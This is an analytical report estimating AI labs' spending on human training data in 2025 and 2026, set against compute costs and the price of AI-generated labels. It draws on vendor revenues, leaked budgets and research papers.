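The leading AI labs probably paid outside vendors between $2 billion and $5 billion for human data in 2025, and more in 2026. The labs don't publish a total, so outsiders estimate it from the vendors' revenues and from leaks about the labs' budgets. Both methods give a few billion dollars, well below the most widely quoted industry estimate of over $10 billion for 2025. Neither method shows how much of the money was spent on preference comparisons.

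### What the vendors take in

The two largest vendors had combined revenue of about $2 billion in 2024. Scale AI had $870 million, a figure that Bloomberg first reported and Fortune (2025) repeated. Surge AI had about $1.2 billion, according to a Forbes interview with its founder, Edwin Chen, cited in *AI 数据公司凶猛* by the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (2026). *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 feature in The Verge, puts Surge's revenue at "more than $1 billion".

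*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) gives a much higher figure for Scale's 2024 revenue, above $1.4 billion, next to a chart that credits the research firm Sacra. Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* estimates that Scale's annualized revenue had reached $1.5 billion by the end of that year. The higher figure may therefore be Scale's annualized revenue in late 2024, and the lower one may be its revenue for the whole year.

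Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, and rival labs moved much of their work elsewhere. Mercor was one of the fastest-growing companies afterwards. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents seen by The Information. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for 2025. A Chinese summary by 茄子 misreports the 70% as growth over the first half of 2025, which would imply much higher revenue for that year.

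Handshake began as a job site for college graduates and started selling AI training work in early 2025. Its annualized gross revenue from that work rose from $550 million in January 2026 to nearly $1 billion a few months later, two people familiar with its finances told The Information. Annualized revenue at micro1, a smaller vendor, rose from $10 million to $100 million during 2025, according to a Reuters figure repeated in *Feeding the machine*. Snorkel AI, which makes annotation software, has also added a human data service, but its revenue from that service does not appear to be public.

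| Vendor | Figure | What it measures | First reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | $870 million | Revenue in 2024 | Bloomberg |
| Surge AI | About $1.2 billion | Revenue in 2024 | Forbes |
| Mercor | $614 million | Gross revenue, first half of 2026 | The Information |
| Handshake | Nearly $1 billion | Annualized gross revenue from AI training, spring 2026 | The Information |
| micro1 | $100 million | Annualized revenue, 2025 | Reuters |

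### Why the figures don't simply add up

Annualized revenue, or run rate, is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Mercor's run rate reached $2 billion in June 2026, so it took in about $167 million that month. Its revenue over the previous twelve months was at most $975 million, which assumes that all of its 2025 revenue arrived in the second half of the year. For a company growing this fast, the run rate can be more than double what customers paid over the previous year.

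*AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) calls the same $2 billion "annual recurring revenue", a label that can make this worse. The term comes from subscription software, where customers keep paying until they cancel. Labs buy human data in projects and aren't obliged to order another.

Vendors also differ in whether they report gross or net revenue. Gross revenue is everything customers pay, and net revenue is what remains after the vendor pays its annotators. Gross revenue is the right measure of what labs spend. Asplund's *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers* estimates that Handshake's total revenue run rate in April 2026 was $1.1 billion gross and about $450 million net. Its older recruiting business accounts for about $150 million of each figure, assuming that business pays no annotators, which leaves about $950 million gross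 and $300 million net for AI training.

On those numbers, annotators receive about 68% of what Handshake's customers pay, close to the two-thirds that Mercor pays out. Treating the $300 million as the labs' spending would therefore miss more than two-thirds of it. Confusing net with gross may also explain a jump in Handshake's reported run rate. *Feeding the machine* reports that the run rate passed $150 million in November 2025, only two months before The Information's figure of $550 million. If the November figure was net, the gross run rate was already around $475 million, but neither article makes clear whether it was.

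Some of the data vendors' revenue comes from customers other than labs. Companies that build foundation models provided about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, and other customers provided the remaining $55 million or so. The 91% includes younger companies such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, which few people would count as frontier labs. Foody says Mercor's newer customers include application companies and Fortune 500 companies, and its fundraising material lists Citi and the investment firm Blue Owl. Mercor expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. Scale sells to governments and builds applications for businesses, so labs probably account for a smaller share of its revenue than of Mercor's.

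Vendors also buy from one another, so adding up their revenues somewhat overstates what labs spend. In early 2024, Scale asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers because labs wanted coding data. Whatever Scale paid Mercor for that work counts toward both companies' revenue, although labs paid only once. Nobody has published how common such subcontracting is.

### What is known about the labs' budgets

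The most common figure for what each leading lab spends on human data is about $1 billion a year. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu), a post on a recruiting company's blog, credits it to TIME's investigation of the data industry, *How Meta’s $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025). Foundation Capital's *A system of agents brings 'services as software' to life* also puts spending "on the order of $1B per year", but it may be repeating the same estimate instead of confirming it. Foundation Capital helped to start the vendor Turing, so it benefits if the market looks large.

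Leaked OpenAI figures are lower but older. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI expected to spend $500 million on training data "this year" and $200 million a year by the end of the decade. The forecast almost certainly dates from 2024, since it puts 2025 revenue at $4 billion. Actual revenue that year was about $13 billion, according to audited figures reported in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). "Training data" may also include text that OpenAI licenses from publishers, which isn't human data in the sense used here.

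The expected fall to $200 million looks doubtful now. Labs were spending more than ever on human data when Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, spoke to The Verge. He said the need for it should instead shrink as models improve, if the labs are right about where AI is heading. Kourabi and Patel believe OpenAI spends more on data than Anthropic and many other labs because it is trying to improve so many products at once.

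Anthropic's best-known figure covers only RL environments, the simulated tasks that models practice on. The Information first reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the year after September 2025. Barber and Denain repeat the figure in an article for the research group Epoch AI based on interviews with 18 people in the business. No later report seems to confirm that Anthropic spent the money.

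The $1 billion would probably have been hard to spend quickly. Barber and Denain heard that contracts often run from six to seven figures a quarter, and Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies. If twelve of them each received $1 million a quarter, Anthropic would spend $48 million a year, about a twentieth of the reported sum. To reach $1 billion, it would have to pay each about $21 million a quarter, which is a lot for startups that mostly have fewer than 20 employees. Anthropic could spend the money faster by also ordering from large vendors such as Mercor and Surge, which now sell environments too.

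Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025 before it pulled back, according to Sacra. All the large labs use several vendors, so a total of $1 billion for Google is plausible. That would mean spending $200 million with each of five vendors.

### A low and a high total for 2025

Calendar 2025 is the best year to estimate because most of the figures fall in or near it and the $10 billion claim refers to it. The low column below assumes that each vendor grew little and that vendors without public figures sold nothing, while the high column uses generous assumptions at every step.

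| Vendors | Low, $ million | High, $ million | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | 360 | 1,000 | Low: five months at its 2024 pace, then nothing. High: the most its data business can have earned |
| Surge AI | 1,000 | 1,800 | Low: the cautious 2024 figure. High: $1.2 billion plus 50% growth |
| Mercor | 330 | 360 | $361 million, without and with its other customers |
| Handshake | 50 | 200 | Rough estimates from its rising run rate |
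| micro1 | 50 | 100 | The same |
| RL environment startups | 0 | 420 | High: 35 companies with three customers each, all paying $1 million a quarter |
| Turing, Invisible, Labelbox, Snorkel and others | 0 | 1,000 | No public figures, so the high value is an assumption |
| **Total** | **1,790** | **4,880** | |

Scale told The Verge that its data and applications businesses each bring in nine figures, which means between $100 million and $1 billion. The top of that range, used here as Scale's ceiling, is probably too high. Both businesses would have needed to bring in close to $1 billion for Scale to reach the $2 billion in total revenue it had expected for 2025, and some customers left in the middle of that year.

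The buyers' side gives a similar range. For a low total, suppose OpenAI still spent $500 million in 2025 and four other labs averaged half as much:

$$0.5 + 4 \times 0.25 = \$1.5 \text{ billion}$$

For a high total, take TIME's $1 billion for each of five labs and add Anthropic's environments on top:

$$5 \times 1 + 1 = \$6 \text{ billion}$$

The second sum may count the environments twice, since the $1 billion per lab could already include them. Even without double counting, the buyers' total should be somewhat higher than the sellers' total, because labs' budgets also cover people they hire directly. OpenAI is building its own human data team, and xAI has employed its own AI tutors from the start.

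Both ranges are far below the $10 billion estimated by investors and industry insiders who spoke to The Verge, which warned that there are "no good statistics" on the subject. These sources attributed the vast majority of the spending to about five companies, which would mean that each spent nearly $2 billion, or about a tenth of the $19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. A large lab could afford that, but the vendors' revenues look too small for a $10 billion total. Mercor's run rate at the end of 2025 ($760 million, by Sacra's estimate), Handshake's in January, micro1's $100 million, Surge's 2024 revenue and Scale's full $2 billion forecast add up to $4.6 billion. To reach $10 billion, vendors with no public figures would have had to sell more than these five vendors combined.

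The estimate could still be right if it includes the labs' own annotation staff, licensed data or purchases by companies that don't build frontier models, but without a definition there is no way to tell. Its meaning has already changed as people have repeated it. The Online Journalism Awards entry *The invisible labor of AI* can be read to mean that labs pay Mercor alone $10 billion a year, about 28 times Mercor's actual revenue in 2025.

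An older report also makes the lower range more believable. In June 2025, The Information wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had paid Scale and similar startups "billions of dollars in recent years". If four of the biggest buyers spent billions over a few years, $10 billion in 2025 alone would have been a very sharp increase.

Spending has risen sharply since. Sacra puts Mercor's run rate at $3 billion at the end of October 2026, above the $2.8 billion that Mercor had told investors to expect by December. If it stays at that level, Mercor will take in about $1.9 billion in 2026, five times as much as in 2025. Handshake is on course for about $900 million if its run rate has stayed near $1 billion since the spring. Together the two vendors would add between $2.2 billion and $2.4 billion to the 2025 totals. If every other vendor's revenue stayed flat, the total for 2026 would be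 $4 billion to $7 billion. The true figure would be lower if labs moved orders from Scale or Surge to the newer vendors, as some did after the Meta deal.

### How much of the money buys comparisons?

Nobody outside the labs and vendors knows how much of the spending goes to comparisons, because none of the public figures separates them from other human data. The possible range is very wide. If five labs each bought a dataset the size of Llama 2's every quarter, the 20 datasets would cost $200 million at Lambert's upper estimate of $10 million each. That is 4% of the high total for 2025 and 11% of the low one. If math and science specialists made the same comparisons at $67.50 per comparison, the datasets would cost $1.9 billion, which is 39% of the high total and more than the low one.

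Labs' reported orders suggest that comparisons now take a smaller share of spending than they did in 2023. People who write rubrics told The Verge that it isn't unusual to spend ten hours or more on a single one, and people in the data industry said that labs order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics per training run. At the billed rate of $135 an hour, ten hours of a math or science specialist's time costs a lab about $1,350. At that price, 10,000 rubrics would cost $13.5 million, more than Lambert's highest estimate for Llama 2's comparisons, and 100,000 would cost $135 million.

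If five labs each ordered 100,000 rubrics for two training runs a year, they would spend $1.35 billion on rubrics alone. That is less than the high total for 2025, but it is three-quarters of the low one. Either spending was well above the low total, or many orders were smaller, quicker or cheaper than insiders described. Vendors benefit from describing large orders, and a rubric for a simple question surely takes less than ten hours.

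Environments also take a growing part of the budget. Barber and Denain found a typical price of $200 to $2,000 per task, though an unusually complex software engineering task can cost $20,000. At typical prices, Anthropic's billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. The simulated software in which a model carries out the tasks can be fairly cheap. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, while a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. Five hundred would cost $10 million, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models, which works much less well with comparisons.

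Spending on comparisons can hold steady even if their share of the market shrinks. For example, if they fell from half of a $2 billion market to a fifth of a $5 billion one, labs would still spend $1 billion on them. These shares are invented, since no public source supports any particular percentage for either year. Chen told The Verge that new kinds of training data complement the old ones and that demand is "always increasing". He sells both, so he has an interest in saying this, but *Feeding the machine* also reports that labs were still buying the older types.

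The categories also overlap. A specialist who grades two answers against a rubric produces a preference, but a vendor might bill the work as evaluation. An environment combines ordinary software with tasks and grading criteria from experts. Even a leaked invoice might not show what share of a budget went to human preferences, unless it described the work in detail.

### Buyers became more careful in 2026

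Mercor and Handshake are growing, but their customers are showing some caution. 虎嗅网 reports that model developers have begun to calculate the return on the data they buy by training a model with and without a purchased dataset and comparing the results. They have also blacklisted vendors whose data turned out to be a mess. They have good reason to check. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, and a check of 138 of its problems found substantial faults in 82 (59.4%). If a widely used public test can contain that many errors, a private dataset that only one customer sees may well contain more.

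One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently, and the reasons they list include saving the vendor's margin and keeping training plans secret. A lab that hires its own experts can buy more hours for the same budget. Vendor revenues would then fall even though labs collected just as much human data, so those revenues may become a worse guide to total spending.

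Labs can also save money by buying non-exclusive environments, which the vendor may sell to other labs too. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive environments cost four to five times as much. Buying a non-exclusive one therefore saves a lab 75% to 80%, but its competitors can train on the same tasks.

Prices in China are no longer obviously lower. People in the industry told 虎嗅网 that a record of the steps a user took in an application can draw an offer of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440). A record of a work task with every operation included can sell for about 10,000 yuan (nearly $1,500). These records, called trajectories, differ from American RL tasks, but their prices fall almost entirely within the same $200 to $2,000 range. At 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each, 10,000 records cost $1.5 million to $4.4 million. The founder of one profitable application company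 was tempted to sell his users' data after he saw what DeepSeek and other developers would pay for it.

A Chinese developer may turn 100,000 purchased examples into 300,000 by changing their form, so the vendor can't sell it the same material again and has to find a new subject. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba all increased their outside purchases in 2026, while Moonshot, which develops Kimi, seldom buys from outside, according to one vendor. But Kourabi and Patel think Surge sells to Moonshot. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027 and is looking for customers among Chinese model developers, so it evidently expects more demand in the region.

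None of this has reduced total spending so far, but if spending starts to fall, it could fall quickly. Labs already divide their orders among several vendors and can move them at short notice. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. The Australian vendor Appen once earned 80% of its revenue from five technology companies. Its market value fell from more than $4.3 billion in August 2020 to less than $130 million by the end of 2025.

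## Does human data cost more than compute?

Over a year, labs spend much less on human data than on compute, the chip time that trains and runs their models. But human data can cost as much as the final training run for a released model, and several times as much as that run's reinforcement learning stage. For 2024, for example, OpenAI expected to spend about as much on training data as it spent on final training runs, but only a tenth of what it spent on all its research computing.

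### A year of revenue against six training runs

The claim that data costs more than compute comes mainly from Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, which estimates that data labeling cost about 3.1 times as much as compute in 2024. They calculated the cost of data by adding up the estimated revenues of major vendors, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. They calculated the cost of compute by adding up the reported training costs of leading models released that year, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2. They counted only marginal compute, meaning the chip time for the final training run, and excluded data centers and earlier research.

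The two totals don't cover the same activity. The vendors' revenue includes data for experiments, evaluations, abandoned models and models that came out the following year, as well as work for customers that don't build frontier models. The compute total covers only one successful run for each model. It includes no Google models, although Google was one of Scale's large customers.

Adding GPT-4.5 to the list of models lowers the ratio from 3.1 to about 1.9. OpenAI probably trained it between May and September 2024 but released it in early 2025, so it isn't on the list. Epoch AI estimates that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Middle values from those ranges give a cost of about $390 million. Scale and Surge took in about $2 billion in 2024, so the original ratio of 3.1 implies about $650 million of compute for all the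 listed models, or roughly $108 million per model.

Zhu and Kang also report that labeling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew only 1.3-fold. The 88-fold figure can't describe the whole market. If vendors took in $2 billion in 2024, it would put their 2023 total at about $23 million, and Meta's comparisons for Llama 2 alone probably cost at least a quarter of that. Zhu and Kang say the figure is largely due to Mercor, which grew from $1 million to $100 million in annualized revenue, and they don't expect such rates to last. But an extra $99 million from Mercor would barely change a $2 billion total, so the 88-fold figure probably reflects growth rates at individual companies.

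### What $100 per example assumes

Zhu and Kang's two case studies produce much higher ratios. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, spent about $500,000 on compute to train its reasoning model MiniMax-M1 with reinforcement learning on about 140,000 examples. If each human-labeled example cost $100, as Zhu and Kang assumed, the data would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the compute. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, used $360 of compute and 600 examples. At $100 each, the examples would cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the compute.

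Both compute figures leave out the cost of training the original model. MiniMax and the SkyRL team each started from an existing language model, and the $500,000 and $360 covered only the compute used to improve it. The ratios therefore compare the cost of data with the cost of the cheapest stage of training.

The $100 is an assumption too. It is plausible for a specialist's work, since half an hour from a math or science expert costs a lab about $67.50. But Zhu and Kang apply it on the condition that a person labeled each example, and according to its technical report, MiniMax took math problems from public sources and generated logic puzzles with software. MiniMax may have paid very little for many of its examples.

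Zhu and Kang point out that data would still cost more than compute if their price per example were ten times too high. At $10 per example, the data would cost about 3 times as much as the compute for MiniMax and 17 times as much for SkyRL-SQL. The two costs would be equal at $3.57 per example for MiniMax and 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL. People can't write and check hard math problems for $3.57 each, but software can generate puzzles for less. The case studies therefore show what human-made data would have cost, which may not be what the companies paid.

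MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development (R&D) compute in the year to September 2025, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Even if MiniMax had paid $100 for every example, the data would have cost $14 million, a tenth of that.

### How much research compute goes into final runs?

Before a final run, a lab tests ideas at smaller scales, generates synthetic data and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total R&D compute at three companies.

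| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, come from the documents they published before going public in January 2026. Denain and Wu mostly calculated the cost of final runs by estimating the number of calculations each model took, dividing by the number a chip performs in an hour of real use, and multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. The results are uncertain. The video model Hailuo 02 accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending, and its cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

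OpenAI's $5 billion also depends on an assumption about research compute. Epoch AI started from press reports that the company spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and recorded $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years, so it spent more on research compute in 2024 than it recorded. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, which doubles the research figure to $2 billion. A three-year spread would make it $3 billion and bring total R&D compute to $6 billion. The reports drew on documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last months of the year.

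These shares make it possible to convert a ratio based on final runs into one based on all R&D compute:

$$\frac{\text{human data}}{\text{R\&D compute}} = \frac{\text{human data}}{\text{final-run compute}} \times \frac{\text{final-run compute}}{\text{R\&D compute}}$$

Final runs take up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute. At that share, Zhu and Kang's ratio of data cost to compute cost falls from 3.1 to 0.30 when all R&D compute is counted. At MiniMax's share of 22.6%, it falls to 0.70. Data would cost more than R&D compute only if the share were above 32%, and it is well below that at all three companies.

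OpenAI's budget allows a better comparison, because both figures come from the same company and probably the same year. Its leaked forecast of $500 million for training data is slightly more than the $480 million it spent on final training runs. The forecast equals 10% of R&D compute spending, or 8% to 13% depending on whether the research cost is treated as a three-year expense or left unadjusted. Including the $1.8 billion OpenAI spent on running models for its users lowers the share to about 7%. If the forecast includes licensed text, human data cost even less.

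Final-run compute is still a useful denominator for estimating what it would cost to catch up with a frontier lab. A company that already knows which methods work can skip much of the experimentation, so its spending would be closer to the cost of the final run. But it may also avoid much of the cost of human data. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. An estimate of the cost of copying a frontier model should therefore exclude the original developer's failed experiments and any human data that the copier can replace with another model's answers.

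### What company accounts rule out

Company accounts can set an upper limit on human data spending, because a company can't have spent more on it than its total costs minus compute. Using reporting by The Information, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, $2.7 billion on serving customers and $2.9 billion on everything else. That $2.9 billion covered all of Anthropic's staff as well as its vendors, so human data cost less than 71% as much as R&D compute, and probably far less. If Anthropic spent $1 billion on human data, the figure TIME gives for each leading lab, that was 24% of what it spent on R&D compute.

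This limit depends on how The Information's source classified the costs. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training its models, and Epoch AI assumed all of that went to compute. If some of it paid for data, the limit would be higher.

The Chinese companies' accounts give tighter limits because they list staff costs separately. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax had $86 million of costs other than compute and staff, compared with $142 million of R&D compute. Z.ai had $48 million of such costs in the first half of the year, compared with $183 million of R&D compute. Even if all of those costs had been payments to data vendors, human data would have cost 61% as much as R&D compute at MiniMax and 26% as much at Z.ai. Those costs also included marketing and other expenses.

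Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, before selling shares to the public. The filing reports $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Neither that article nor Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*, which covers the filing in detail, gives a separate figure for human data.

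The $8.945 billion includes the cost of answering customers' requests, which is separate from training. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the money went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. R&D compute therefore cost more than $4.5 billion in six months, more than in all of 2025.

Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in that half-year, so its operating costs were about $17 billion. Subtracting compute leaves $8 billion for everything else, including staff. If the compute line contains no payments for data, human data must have cost less than compute. The gap is surely much larger, since Mercor's revenue from all its customers in the same six months was $614 million, about 7% of Anthropic's compute expense.

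Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose to $9.863 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the total for the year will be about $28.7 billion. The industry's spending on human data this year is probably $4 billion to $7 billion, which is 14% to 24% of Anthropic's total. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*.

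Zhu and Kang expected data costs to keep growing rapidly while growth in compute costs might slow. Growth in total compute spending hasn't slowed. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, compares Anthropic's spending of nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 with $433 million in all of 2023, and puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. Estimated spending on human data grew by a factor of only about 1.4 to 2.2 between 2025 and 2026. A lab with Anthropic's growth and a $1 billion data budget in 2025 would need to spend more than $4 billion on data in 2026 to keep the same ratio of data to compute spending. The forecast could still hold for the compute costs of final training runs, which labs rarely publish.

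### One model: Llama 2

Llama 2 is one of the few models with usable figures for both human data and compute. Meta reported that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 3,311,616 hours of Nvidia A100 chip time across four model sizes. The largest model accounted for 1,720,320 of those hours. Lambert estimates that the 1.4 million preference comparisons cost $6–10 million.

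Meta used its own computing clusters, so a rental price is only a proxy for what it paid. At $2 per chip-hour, the compute would have cost about $6.6 million, and the comparisons cost 0.9 to 1.5 times as much. A higher assumed price per chip-hour would lower that ratio.

| Price per A100-hour | Pretraining compute | Ratio if comparisons cost $6 million | Ratio if they cost $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
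| $1 | $3.3 million | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| $2 | $6.6 million | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| $3 | $9.9 million | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Meta used the comparisons to tune the smaller models as well as the largest, so dividing by the largest model's compute alone would be misleading. It would raise the ratio at $2 an hour to between 1.7 and 2.9. The reported hours also leave out the compute for RLHF and experiments. If final runs made up the same share of R&D compute at Meta as at OpenAI in 2024, Llama 2's R&D compute would have cost about $69 million, and the comparisons would have cost between 9% and 15% of that.

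So for this model, preference data and pretraining compute probably cost roughly the same. Llama 2 was cheap to pretrain by later standards. GPT-4.5's final run cost about 60 times as much by the estimate above. To spend that much on preference data, a lab would have to buy more than 50 million comparisons at Lambert's highest price per comparison.

### RLHF uses little compute

Human data looks most expensive when compared with the compute for the training stage that uses it. Ouyang and colleagues measured compute for InstructGPT in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion calculations per second for a full day. Pretraining the underlying model, GPT-3, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Training it to imitate written answers took 4.9, and the reinforcement learning run took 60. Together, these two later stages used 1.8% as much compute as pretraining.

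At $2 per chip-hour, the reinforcement learning run would cost about $31,000 and GPT-3's pretraining about $1.9 million. This rough estimate assumes that training runs on A100 chips at 30% of their maximum speed of 312 trillion calculations per second, so one petaflop/s-day costs about $510.

If each of the 33,207 rankings used to train the reward model took 15 minutes, which is a guess, and OpenAI paid $27 an hour, the rankings cost about $224,000. That is seven times the cost of the reinforcement learning run but 12% of the cost of pretraining. Both compute costs would have been higher on the older chips OpenAI used. The estimate is still consistent with the team's statement that its data collection and training runs, including experiments, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did.

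Reinforcement learning has since come to use more compute. For OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models, released from late 2024, Epoch AI allows for additional training that used 1% to 30% as much compute as the base model. At the top of that range, the share of compute used for this stage would be about 18 times OpenAI's share in 2022. The same human data bill would then be much smaller relative to the cost of that compute.

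### Paying for the text itself

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025), Kandpal and Raffel considered what it would cost to pay people to write the text used to pretrain 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Even assuming low wages, they estimated that the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models.

Llama 2 shows why the result is so large. Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, or about 1.5 trillion words. A person writing 30 words a minute would need about 830 million hours to write that much. At $4 an hour, the wages would come to $3.3 billion, about 500 times the compute cost at $2 per chip-hour.

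No lab has paid a bill like this. Most of the writers produced their text for other reasons and received nothing from AI companies. The calculation also gives the cost of writing the text again from scratch, and a buyer may pay far less than that to use it, because an author can license one book to many buyers. Kandpal and Raffel argue on grounds of fairness that paying the people behind the data ought to be the largest expense. Their ratio doesn't conflict with the lower ones for OpenAI and Anthropic, because those are based on money that labs spent or planned to spend on data.

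### Ratios by denominator and year

A ratio above 1 in the table means the data costs more than the compute. The rows for InstructGPT and Llama 2 assume $2 per chip-hour.

| Year | Human data | Compute | Data ÷ compute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | InstructGPT rankings, about $224,000 | One reinforcement learning run | 7 | Assumed time per ranking |
| 2022 | The same rankings | GPT-3 pretraining | 0.12 | The same |
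| 2023 | Llama 2 comparisons, $6–10 million | Pretraining of four models | 0.9–1.5 | Outside estimate of the data bill |
| 2024 | Vendors' revenue | Final runs of leading models | 3.1 | Zhu and Kang compare a year of sales with single runs |
| 2024 | Vendors' revenue | R&D compute, if final runs are 9.6% of it | 0.30 | Applies OpenAI's share to every lab |
| 2024 | OpenAI's forecast, $500 million | OpenAI's final runs | 1.0 | May include licensed text |
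| 2024 | The same forecast | OpenAI's R&D compute | 0.10 | The same |
| 2025 | MiniMax-M1 examples at $100 each | Reinforcement learning only | 28 | Hypothetical price |
| 2025 | SkyRL-SQL examples at $100 each | Reinforcement learning only | 167 | Hypothetical price |
| 2025 | All Anthropic's costs except compute | Anthropic's R&D compute | Below 0.71 | An upper limit that includes all staff |
| 2026 | The whole industry's human data, $4–7 billion | All of Anthropic's compute | 0.14–0.24 | Many buyers' data against one lab's compute |
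| 2016–2024 | Wages to rewrite all pretraining text | Training of 64 models | 10–1,000 | Nobody paid this bill |

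## Is AI feedback still cheaper once label quality is counted?

AI labels are still much cheaper than human ones after allowing for random mistakes. In an example at 2023 prices, this allowance narrows the gap from 11-fold to about 7-fold, and AI labels have become far cheaper since. But AI judges also make some kinds of mistake consistently, such as favoring long answers, and buying more AI labels can't correct those. Human labels are still worth paying for to catch such mistakes, and for some expert questions where AI judges differ sharply from specialists.

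### What an AI label costs

Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that labeling a pair of summaries cost $0.06 with AI and $0.67 with a human. They derived the human figure from a list price and the AI figure from OpenAI's prices for GPT-4. The instructions, the post and both summaries came to about 830 tokens and a short written rationale to 61, which together cost just under $0.03. The researchers doubled this because the model judges each pair twice, with the summaries in opposite order, to cancel out any preference for whichever comes first.

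The gap was far wider a year later in *HRLAIF*, by Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at Tencent. GPT-3.5 compared all nine answers to a prompt for ¥0.32, or about an eighth of a US cent for each of the 36 pairs. Human annotation cost ¥6.3 (about 88 cents) per pair, with three people judging each one, so a single human judgment cost more than 200 times as much as an AI label. The paper also gives a human cost of about ¥150 per prompt, which doesn't match 36 pairs at ¥6.3 each (¥227) and would make human labels about a third cheaper.

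Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the price of human feedback at no less than 100 times that of AI feedback for 2026. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Human or Synthetic?*. Their AI price includes writing the conversation as well as judging it, but judging made up about 99% of the bill because the AI judge voted 32 times on every pair. A single vote would have cost about 0.03 cents. They estimated the human price from what Anthropic paid crowdworkers for an earlier dataset.

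| Source | Date of prices | AI label | Human label | Human ÷ AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 2023 | $0.06 | $0.67 | 11 |
| Li and colleagues | 2024 | $0.0012 | $0.88 for three judgments | About 700 |
| *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 2026 | Under $0.01 | $1 or more | Over 100 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, helpfulness | 2026 | $0.010 | $1.30 | 127 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, summaries | 2026 | $0.019 | $1.30 | 67 |

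These prices leave out some of the work. Lee's estimate, for example, doesn't include setting up the AI labeler. If engineers spend $10,000 of their time writing and testing the labeler's instructions, that adds 10 cents to each label in an order of 100,000, which is more than the label itself costs. Human annotators need instructions too, so part of this expense also applies to human labels.

Having people check AI labels can also cost more than the labels themselves. Li's team had people check 500 AI-labeled pairs in each main category of prompt. For four categories, at ¥6.3 per pair, the check would cost ¥12,600, about twice the ¥5,900 that GPT-3.5 cost for all 18,500 prompts. Together, the labels and the check would still cost less than 1% of the ¥2.8 million that human labels would have cost at ¥150 per prompt.

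The price gap between human and AI labels is much wider when the humans are experts. A half-hour comparison by a math or science specialist costs a lab about $67.50, thousands of times the price of an AI label. But the AI label is good value only if the model can identify the right answer.

### Adjusting the price for random mistakes

A fair comparison needs the cost of a fixed amount of information. Suppose careful readers would choose answer A over answer B with probability ½ + d, where d is the margin that a reward model has to learn. A labeler who records their choice correctly with probability p, and reverses it otherwise, will pick A with probability

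$$p\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+d\right)+(1-p)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-d\right)=\tfrac{1}{2}+(2p-1)\,d$$

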